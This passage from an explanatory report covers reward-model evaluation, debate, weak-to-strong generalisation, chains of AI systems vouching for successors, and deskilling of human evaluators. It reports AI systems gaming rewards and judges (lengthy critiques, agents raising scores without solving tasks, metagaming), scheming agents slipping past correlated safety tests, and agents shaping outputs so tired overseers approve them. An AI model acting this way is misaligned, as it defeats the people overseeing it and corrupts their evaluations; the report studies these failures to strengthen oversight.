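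They then had the trained model also play a critic that argued against each answer before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. But in early trials the critic learned to win nearly every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments, and the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. Debate reduced the problem, but someone still needed to check the judge.

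### Checks during training

Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because they had the correct answers. A company training a chatbot to write letters has no answer key, so it needs people to evaluate the chatbot as it changes. The comparisons used to train the reward model can't replace these evaluations because they cover responses from an earlier version of the chatbot.

Suppose the tax company saves three versions of its chatbot during training. For each one, 400 fresh human comparisons set its letters against those of the original chatbot, in random order and without naming the versions. Advisers also check 400 of its letters for correctness, with the client's file and enough time. The company can use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the gain in reward into a predicted win rate:

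| Version | Gain in reward | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate | Letters the advisers found correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| First | 0.8 | 69% | 68% | 81% |
| Second | 1.5 | 82% | 71% | 80% |
| Third | 2.3 | 91% | 70% | 74% |

The reward model predicts human preferences well for the first version and badly after that. Its scores go on rising while people's preferences level off, so training has begun to exploit its mistakes. (The conversion assumes a similar gain on every question. If the gains vary, the company should convert each pair separately and average the results.)

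In the last column, people prefer the third version to the original 70 percent of the time, but it is correct 7 points less often than the first, slightly more than the roughly 6 points that sampling error would explain. A company that relied on quick comparisons would have no reason to return to an earlier version. It can look for persuasive errors directly by giving evaluators wrong letters from before and after training and counting how many they accept, as Wen and colleagues did.

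As with any anchor set, the company must keep the fresh comparisons out of the training data and recheck its AI judge for each new version.

Automatic scores can hide these problems. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers thanked two colleagues for pointing out that an automatic measure of truthfulness had overstated their trained models' gains. Reading a sample of answers may reveal simpler problems, such as letters that keep getting longer or the stock phrases that Bai and colleagues noticed. A simple count would have exposed the problem in the story experiment, where the trained model answered with the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

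OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded. If the tax company's chatbot starts doing this, the company's advisers should first read the letters where it happened. They still need to read a random sample of the others, because a chatbot can learn what its judge rewards without writing it down.

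## Using one generation of AI to vouch for the next

When the tax company doubts its AI judge, it can ask an adviser to read the letters. Developers of advanced AI may lose this option, because future systems could do research that no person can fully assess. A leading proposal is the gradual bootstrapping described earlier, in which each validated AI helps people validate a slightly stronger one. Developers would deliberately build an evaluation chain, and trust in the last system would depend on every step before it.

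### The chain and its safety assessments

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI model the plan as a numbered series of agents. People first confirm that Agent 0 is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align and test Agent 1. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming, given all the evidence. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, and it joins the team that assesses Agent 2.

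Agent 1 will soon produce evidence about its own successor, so the team must also estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that evidence. If nobody could, the chain of trust would break even if Agent 1 were honest.

The plan assumes that each agent is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, so that the predecessor can align it. At first, people choose the research questions and write the assessments, while agents run experiments. Later, agents propose the methods, invent the measures and draft the assessments. By that stage, the human researchers resemble a funding body reviewing the results of a grant.

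Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing but false assessment even if no agent sabotages the work. One cause is errors in individual results. Researchers can't safely give a powerful agent the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. Someone then has to judge what a good score implies about the agent's behaviour when the stakes are real, and human judgment on this fuzzy task may be systematically flawed.

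Whole fields have made such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physics recovered because people kept testing, but a developer who deploys a dangerous agent because of a false assessment may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

The other cause is errors in combining results. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that the next agent is safe, and all rely on the same theory of how agents come to behave as they do. Each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty, but if the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten fails together.

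### Ten steps at 98 percent

Suppose a chain has ten steps, each assessment is right with probability 0.98, and one wrong assessment invalidates all later ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

Errors shared *between* steps raise this figure. If the ten assessments can only fail together, because of a single shared flaw, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98. If no two errors ever coincide, it is 0.80. Errors shared *within* a step are the danger, because they can make the 0.98 itself wrong.

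Suppose a developer considers 64 possible versions of the next agent, 16 of which are scheming. The developer has four tests, each of which passes every safe version and catches half of the schemers. If the tests miss schemers independently, only one of the 16 will pass all four. That leaves 48 safe versions and one schemer, so a version that passes is safe with probability 48/49, or about 0.98.

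If all four tests have the same blind spot, they miss the same eight schemers, and a version that passes is safe with probability 48/56, or 0.86. A developer who assumed that the tests were independent would report 0.98 at every step. Four such tests provide no more evidence than one, much as a panel of judges with correlated errors provides only as much evidence as a few independent judges. Over ten independent steps of this kind, the chance that the whole chain is right falls from 0.82 to 0.21. Even if the steps all succeed or fail together, that chance cannot exceed 0.86.

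A track record can't settle the matter either, because by the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 2 percent per step would take about 150 generations without a failure.

Some shared weaknesses are easy to spot, such as two papers' reliance on the same technique for looking inside a model. Others appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every earlier result that assumed this was impossible can no longer be relied on. A developer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, which would leave less to combine, but would then be relying on that agent's judgment of what is important.

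### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why they may be worse when AI does the work:

1. Training rewards agents for research that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what is going on.
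3. Copies of one agent share their weights and training, so their errors are more correlated than those of separate human researchers.
4. Agents produce far more research, which leaves reviewers less time for each result and allows more hidden connections between results.
5. Solutions for very advanced systems may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

Better checklists would help with the second problem and more reviewers with the fourth, but no amount of human review would solve the fifth. Bowkis and colleagues cite many errors by current models but do not measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human errors in the same kind of research. The claim that AI research will be harder to check is therefore plausible, but still a prediction.

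### Learning from a weaker teacher

At every step of the chain, a weaker evaluator has to guide a stronger system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this that researchers can run today. They trained a strong model on labels from a weak one, with the weak model standing in for people. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

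**PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)**

The best possible score is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. Suppose a weak model answers 70 percent of tax questions correctly. A strong model trained on its answers gets 85 percent, and the same strong model trained on correct answers gets 90 percent. The strong model trained on the weak model's answers gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

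The student can overtake its teacher because it already knows much of tax law, and the labels mainly show it what the task is. It can also ignore the teacher's random mistakes. But if the teacher always applies an outdated allowance, the student may learn the same error. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its analysis, the student is limited mainly by the quality of the weak model and by the training objective, and it will overfit to the weak labels if it trains for too long.

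Some evidence favors keeping the steps small. In tests on small models, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size. But smaller steps mean more steps, and each one can fail. Engels (2025) modelled this trade-off in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one AI oversees another. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger of two chess players would score about 91 percent, the estimated success rate was 52 percent for debate and at most 14 percent for the other three games. Games are a crude stand-in for safety research, so these figures are not forecasts.

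A more basic limitation of PGR is that calculating it requires correct answers. Researchers can use it to compare training methods on questions they can already answer, but not to measure how well a method worked on questions nobody can answer.

### Automated researchers in 2026

Anthropic has tested whether AI agents can do some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) for a pair of small open models. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and cost about $18,000.

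The agents could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so some of that 0.97 may come from fitting the test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise.

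The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The researchers had predicted none of these ways, and they disqualified the entries they caught. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research may shift from having ideas to evaluating them.

A second study came closer to the chain of one AI generation vouching for the next. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents train models to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Human researchers had also submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the 28 researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

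Claude Sonnet 5 then created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples.

This is evidence that one model can help align a stronger one, but the early version had already received some alignment training, and the capability gap was small. AI models also carried out and graded the audit, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit's score, so most of the steps behind the 65 percent figure involved AI. The experiment shows that an agent can reduce faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that new or rare faults may have no benchmark, which would leave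 the agents with no score to improve.

### Debate and decomposition

Debate is meant to help a judge who could not assess an answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that a judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

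*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on whether debate between AIs improves people's judgments. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

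The gain is encouraging, but 57.6 percent is not much better than guessing. Weighted voting by groups of people reached 65.3 percent. AI judges benefited less consistently from debate. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 percent while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, although that fall may be due to chance. Both were still much more accurate than the people, so the results cast doubt on how much debate helps AI judges but don't justify replacing them with people.

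Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

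Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result complicates the case for small steps. A weak teacher seems to do better when its student is only slightly stronger, but a critic barely better than the judge may not help at all.

Training puts more pressure on the judge. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, Kenton and colleagues chose a weaker judge to stand in for the previous generation of AI. When they weakened it further, the model being trained learned to exploit it sooner. Letting that model answer the critic made up for the weaker judge.

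Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that people can check. For a safety assessment, one part might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one. Answering that still takes judgment, and experts may disagree. Decomposition is useful as long as the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

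Someone also has to put the parts of a safety assessment back together. The parts are probabilities that depend on one another, so the whole can be wrong even when each part is right, unlike a proof, which is valid if every step is valid. In the example with four tests, a person could check each test perfectly and still get 0.98 instead of 0.86 by multiplying as if the tests were independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to handle this.

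### Starting with the research that people can check

Carlsmith raised the concern about circularity mentioned earlier but still thinks the plan has a real chance. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a PGR. Some resembles ordinary science, where people can test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics. The rest is conceptual, as in philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people can only think and argue, and have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

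Carlsmith proposes automating testable research first, then using large amounts of it to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. Agents could run thousands of experiments on debate and other methods, using questions whose answers are known but hidden from the participants. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results in that field with the help of an AI that has never seen them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find them.

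Researchers could study generalisation in a similar way. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, researchers can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. The result is evidence about how the model would do on the third level, though it may not carry over, just as skill on checkable tasks does not always carry over to fuzzy ones.

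The proposal's first goal is only an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, not a superintelligence, and people have some experience judging expert work. There is also commercial pressure to solve the same evaluation problems in fields such as biology. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone must combine different kinds of evidence into an overall judgment of risk, but is cautiously optimistic that reaching this goal won't require major conceptual advances.

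An earlier essay by Geoffrey Irving, Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton, *Automation collapse*, challenges the idea that experiments can carry so much of the load. It distinguishes three levels of automation:

| Level | What AI does | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fills in the details of a safety method that people designed | The overall method |
| 2 | Designs the method | Results of experiments |
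| 3 | Designs the method and explains why it works | The explanation, as well as the results |

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* places current uses of AI in safety research, such as monitoring models and auditing them automatically, at the first level.

Irving and colleagues argue that people still have to understand the method at the second level, although it seems to free them from this. To rely on the experiments, people need a good reason to believe that an unsafe system would have failed those experiments. Anyone who has such a reason has in effect designed a safety method, with AI filling in the details, so the second level becomes the same as the first. People can avoid this by moving to the third level, but then they have to check the AI's arguments, which may be very difficult.

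Irving and colleagues say that a collapsed scheme could still make research much faster, and ask only that it meet the same standard as a method designed by people. This is the test suggested earlier for any AI judge, applied to a whole research programme: would a bad system have got a worse result? Carlsmith's experiments could help answer this, but someone would still have to argue that success on questions with known answers justifies trust on questions without them.

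To test which side is closer to the truth, researchers could give non-specialists a model's help with scientific questions that were settled only after its training data ended, along with the evidence available before the questions were settled. The non-specialists would estimate the probability of each answer, and the researchers would compare those estimates with the correct answers, then repeat the exercise with stronger models. If people's estimates stayed accurate as the models' abilities increasingly exceeded their own, Carlsmith's proposal would look much better. If people became more confident without becoming more accurate, the experiments would be giving the false assurance that Irving and colleagues warn about.

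Bowkis and colleagues expect problems when evidence is combined, so some of the questions should come with several studies that share a hidden false assumption. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI to help find the errors.

Developers could also test the chain on their own past models. They would give an older model and a team of researchers only the evidence available when a newer model came out, and ask them to predict which faults people would later discover. Several generations of models already have enough of a public record for this test. If the predictions were wrong, developers would have a strong reason not to rely on the chain for the next model. Success would be weaker evidence, because the record contains only the faults somebody eventually noticed.

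## How the human expertise behind the labels thins

Any test of an AI on questions with known answers needs people who can establish those answers without its help. The tax company's advisers could do that when they labelled the first anchor set. Five years later, an experienced adviser may be out of practice because the chatbot drafts every letter, and a younger one may never have learned to draft them. The company may struggle to hire anyone else who can do it. The labellers may also paste the hard letters into another chatbot and copy its verdict.

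Deskilling means losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. The term covers both the adviser who is out of practice and the one who never learned. Most of the evidence on deskilling comes from medicine and programming, and very little comes from people who evaluate AI.

### Experts who lose practice

The best-known study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. After that, the tool was on or off depending on the date of the examination, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared these unassisted examinations with those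 from the three months before the tool arrived.

In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795) before the AI tool arrived and 22.4 percent (145 of 648) afterward. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

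The study compared one autumn with one winter rather than randomising doctors to work with or without AI, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The drop remained after adjustment for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the season or other changes in the patients could still explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gave a similar warning in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, although these are rare enough that the study could easily have missed a change.

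A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
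|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly after the removal. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.69. The two studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian result is hard to reconcile with a lasting drop as large as the Polish one, though it is consistent with a smaller drop.

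Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because of when the doctors were measured. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. This is reassuring for doctors who give up the tool, but less so for the tax company. An adviser who labels the anchor set on Friday after working with a chatbot from Monday to Thursday is still using AI on other days, as the Polish doctors were.

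Suppose the share of wrong answers that the advisers catch falls from 90 percent to about 71, a drop of a fifth, like the drop in the Polish detection rate. If 92 of the 400 answers in the anchor set are wrong, the advisers will mark 65 of them as wrong instead of 83. The chatbot's measured accuracy will rise from about 79 to 84 percent, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

Longer studies have a different problem, because doctors may improve over the years anyway, and that could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but such improvement could also explain it.

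### Novices who never acquire the skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. After up to 35 minutes of coding, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

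The gap was widest on debugging questions, the part of the quiz closest to evaluating an AI's work. The likely reason is that people without the assistant made more errors along the way and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether the gap would last through months of using Trio at work.

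Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found that people can also fail to understand work they have just submitted. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students who used the agent wrote more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about their own code.

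The agent also made it harder to tell from students' games who was competent. Students who knew more about web programming at the start wrote more accurate games with the chatbot, but prior knowledge made no clear difference to the games written with the agent. It still predicted how well students with the agent understood the code. A company that chose its labellers by the quality of work they produce with AI could therefore end up with people who can't evaluate that work.

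Training with AI doesn't always have this effect. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI detection did better in later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

Nobody knows how common the problem is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but show them applying skills they already have. The paper acknowledges that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

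### Fewer people entering the field

Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse figures reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programmes lost 27 percent, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. The graduate decline is more worrying for evaluation because the hardest benchmarks need people with advanced training.

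Early-career mathematicians are also having doubts about staying in the field. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

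Neither source measures how well people can evaluate anything. Computer science had been one of the fastest-growing subjects, so a smaller intake may still include as many excellent programmers as the intake of a decade ago. The mathematicians were describing what they expected to happen, and a mathematician who leaves a university might take a job checking AI proofs. Any effect on the supply of experts would take years to appear.

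The risk is greatest in narrow specialities. For example, a Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture isn't worth much until someone who understands the conjecture has read its formal statement. If only a few dozen people in a field can do this, losing a handful of them would matter.

### Human labels that come from AI

Labellers can also hand the work to a model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used an LLM when asked to write summaries.

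More recent figures vary widely by platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded what participants copied, pasted and typed. They suspected AI use if someone copied a question and pasted in outside text, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, these criteria flagged 83.7 percent of the 49 participants from Mechanical Turk and 8 percent of the 50 from Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. All the Prolific participants denied using AI.

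These are suspicions, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together. The survey asked for written opinions, whereas a labeller who reads a chatbot's verdict and clicks "correct" pastes no text, so AI use would be harder to detect in labelling.

Telling people not to use AI may not stop them. In the first pilot for the Trio experiment, 35 percent of the group without an assistant used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. Shen and Tamkin moved to another platform, where they could confirm from screen recordings that people were following the rule.

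Experts also use LLMs when the rules forbid it. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied the reviewers of ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Some reviewers were banned from using LLMs at all, while others could use one to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5 percent of those under the ban said they had used an LLM, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser policy reported at least one forbidden use.

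An automatic detector suggested wider AI use. It classified only 52.2 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban, and 37.0 percent under the looser policy. Some reviewers may have hidden their AI use or ignored the survey, but detectors are also unreliable. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on reviews from another conference, ICLR 2026. One classified 24 percent of them as AI-generated, and the other 5 percent.

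The policy had almost no effect on the conference's results. The acceptance rate was 27.0 percent under the ban and 26.5 percent under the looser policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Perhaps using AI did not change the reviewers' judgments, or perhaps the two groups used it too similarly for a difference to show. Either way, organisers who looked only at scores and decisions would not have noticed that many reviewers were breaking the rules.

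### Bainbridge's irony

Engineers worried about this long before LLMs. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. The operator still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. This takes more skill than routine operation, but the operator gets less practice because the machine handles the routine. She also noticed that the people monitoring the first automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

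Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent keeps asking its user for approval, and the user gradually stops reading the requests closely. With fewer reasons to look for evidence or consider alternatives, the user gets worse at both. If the developer trains the agent on these approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to approve, and the next user will have even less reason to think them through. The reward would then depend on a tired reviewer who can be misled, much like the evaluators in the story experiment who accepted persuasive wrong answers.

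Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a user can judge the page a search engine returns, but has to follow an agent's long series of actions as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be slow, but they don't show that it will fail. Mitchell and colleagues also argue against relying on better explanations, because a reader needs judgment to assess an explanation, and a wrong one can mislead.

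The weakest part of their case is applying evidence about people who use AI to people who oversee it. Much of their evidence that skills decline comes from people who used AI to write, program or examine patients. A person who spends all day looking for errors in AI output might get better at finding them. None of the experiments described here followed evaluators for long enough to find out.

### When losing a skill does not matter

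AI can improve expert work, and in those cases losing an unaided skill may be acceptable. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and the rate of false alarms was no higher. The radiologists' unaided skill matters little to a patient unless the AI fails.

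New skills can also replace old ones. Shen and Tamkin give the example of accounting software, which took over raw calculation and left professionals more time for tax strategy. They also expect remembering a programming language's exact syntax to matter less than designing a system well. Unaided experts are also not always a high standard. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it.

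But the researchers in the mammography trial could show that AI helped because they could also count the cancers that appeared between screenings. That count did not depend on the opinion of the AI or of the radiologists who used it. With such an outside check, a company can let its experts rely on AI as much as they like and measure how well the combination works. For a letter about an unusual estate, the adviser's verdict may be the only check, and if the adviser got it from a model, the company has none.

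### Why the figures can improve as independence falls

Suppose the tax company's judge and its advisers are each right on 90 percent of answers, and their mistakes are independent. The advisers then start copying some of their verdicts from a chatbot that runs on the same model as the judge and always agrees with it. The company's figures would change like this:

| Share of labels copied | Agreement with the judge | Agreement between two advisers | Accuracy of the labels | Judge's mistakes that the labels catch |
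|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 25% | 86.5% | 83% | 90% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 91% | 86.5% | 90% | 45% |
| 75% | 95.5% | 92% | 90% | 22.5% |

The judge appears to improve, and so do the advisers, who agree with one another more often. Even a lawyer who checked the labels against the statute would find them as accurate as before. Only the figures in the last column get worse, and the company can't fill them in without finding some of the judge's mistakes independently.

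The correction for human error described earlier would make things worse. If the company still assumed that its advisers made independent errors on 10 percent of answers, it would estimate the judge's accuracy at about 96 percent when a quarter of the labels were copies, and at 101 percent when half were. The company would at least know that something was wrong in the second case, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

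Simple attention checks may not help. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, seeing a model's suggestions strongly affected people's labels, but they failed basic comprehension questions about as often as they did without suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Labellers working alone assigned the theme "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions assigned it to 19.

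Each kind of thinning needs its own measurement:

| Possible change | What the company could measure | Result that would suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced advisers lose practice | The same advisers' catch rate without AI, on sets of equal difficulty, every few months | The rate falls |
| New advisers never learn | New recruits' catch rate without AI after a year in the job | Each year's recruits do worse than the last |
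| Fewer people enter the field | How many available people pass a fixed test in each speciality | The number falls, or a few people do most of the labelling |
| Labels come from AI | Ordinary labels against labels of the same answers from supervised sessions | Ordinary labels repeat more of the judge's mistakes |

The advisers should take the tests when they are fresh, so that the company doesn't mistake fatigue within a session for a lasting loss of skill.

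Mitchell and colleagues list some signs that are easier to collect. Reviewers may spend less time on each item while approving the same share, disagree with the AI less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Each sign could also mean that the chatbot has improved and given reviewers less to dispute. Planted errors help to distinguish a better chatbot from worse reviewing. If reviewers disagree less but still catch as many planted errors, the chatbot has probably improved. If they also catch fewer planted errors, they have probably become less careful or less able. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that any measure can become misleading once people have a reason to do well on it.

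Most of these comparisons need a baseline. If the company first tests its advisers after they have used a chatbot for three years, it will learn how many errors they catch now, but not how many they would have caught before they started using it.

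## Keeping human evaluators competent and accountable

The tax company can still get a baseline if it tests its advisers before they have used the chatbot for long. It then has to keep them good at marking answers without AI and give outsiders reason to believe they are.

### What pilots do to stay in practice

Airlines have a similar problem, because automation does much of the flying and pilots must take over when it fails. In a NASA study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-eye skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

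A working group of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, cites the study as showing that these cognitive skills erode quickly without practice. But the study compared pilots with one another instead of following them over time, so it is weak evidence of how quickly the skills erode. Its results also suggested that pilots may keep these skills better if they actively follow the flight while the automation is flying. The cognitive skills are the closer comparison for evaluators, whose job is mostly recognising failures.

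US rules require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and to pass regular proficiency checks. Most other guidance on maintaining flying skills is advisory, including two FAA documents. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions permit. It also warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for the number. *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying.

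European airlines have widely different policies on manual flying, according to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Some require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA advises airlines to use flight data to check whether manual flying makes their flights less precise, and to adjust their policies accordingly.

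This evidence doesn't show how many hours the tax company's advisers should work without AI. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that a few may not be enough, while the Norwegian one suggests that any loss of skill may fade after a complete break from AI. The company could therefore try giving its advisers a week or two away from the chatbot before they label an anchor set. This is a guess based on two studies of a different skill, so the company should measure whether it helps.

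Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work too, and rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They did not measure the effects of either proposal.

### Requalification and a reserve of labels

Each adviser could requalify once a year by marking 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones without AI help. The test includes right answers because an adviser who rejected everything would otherwise pass.

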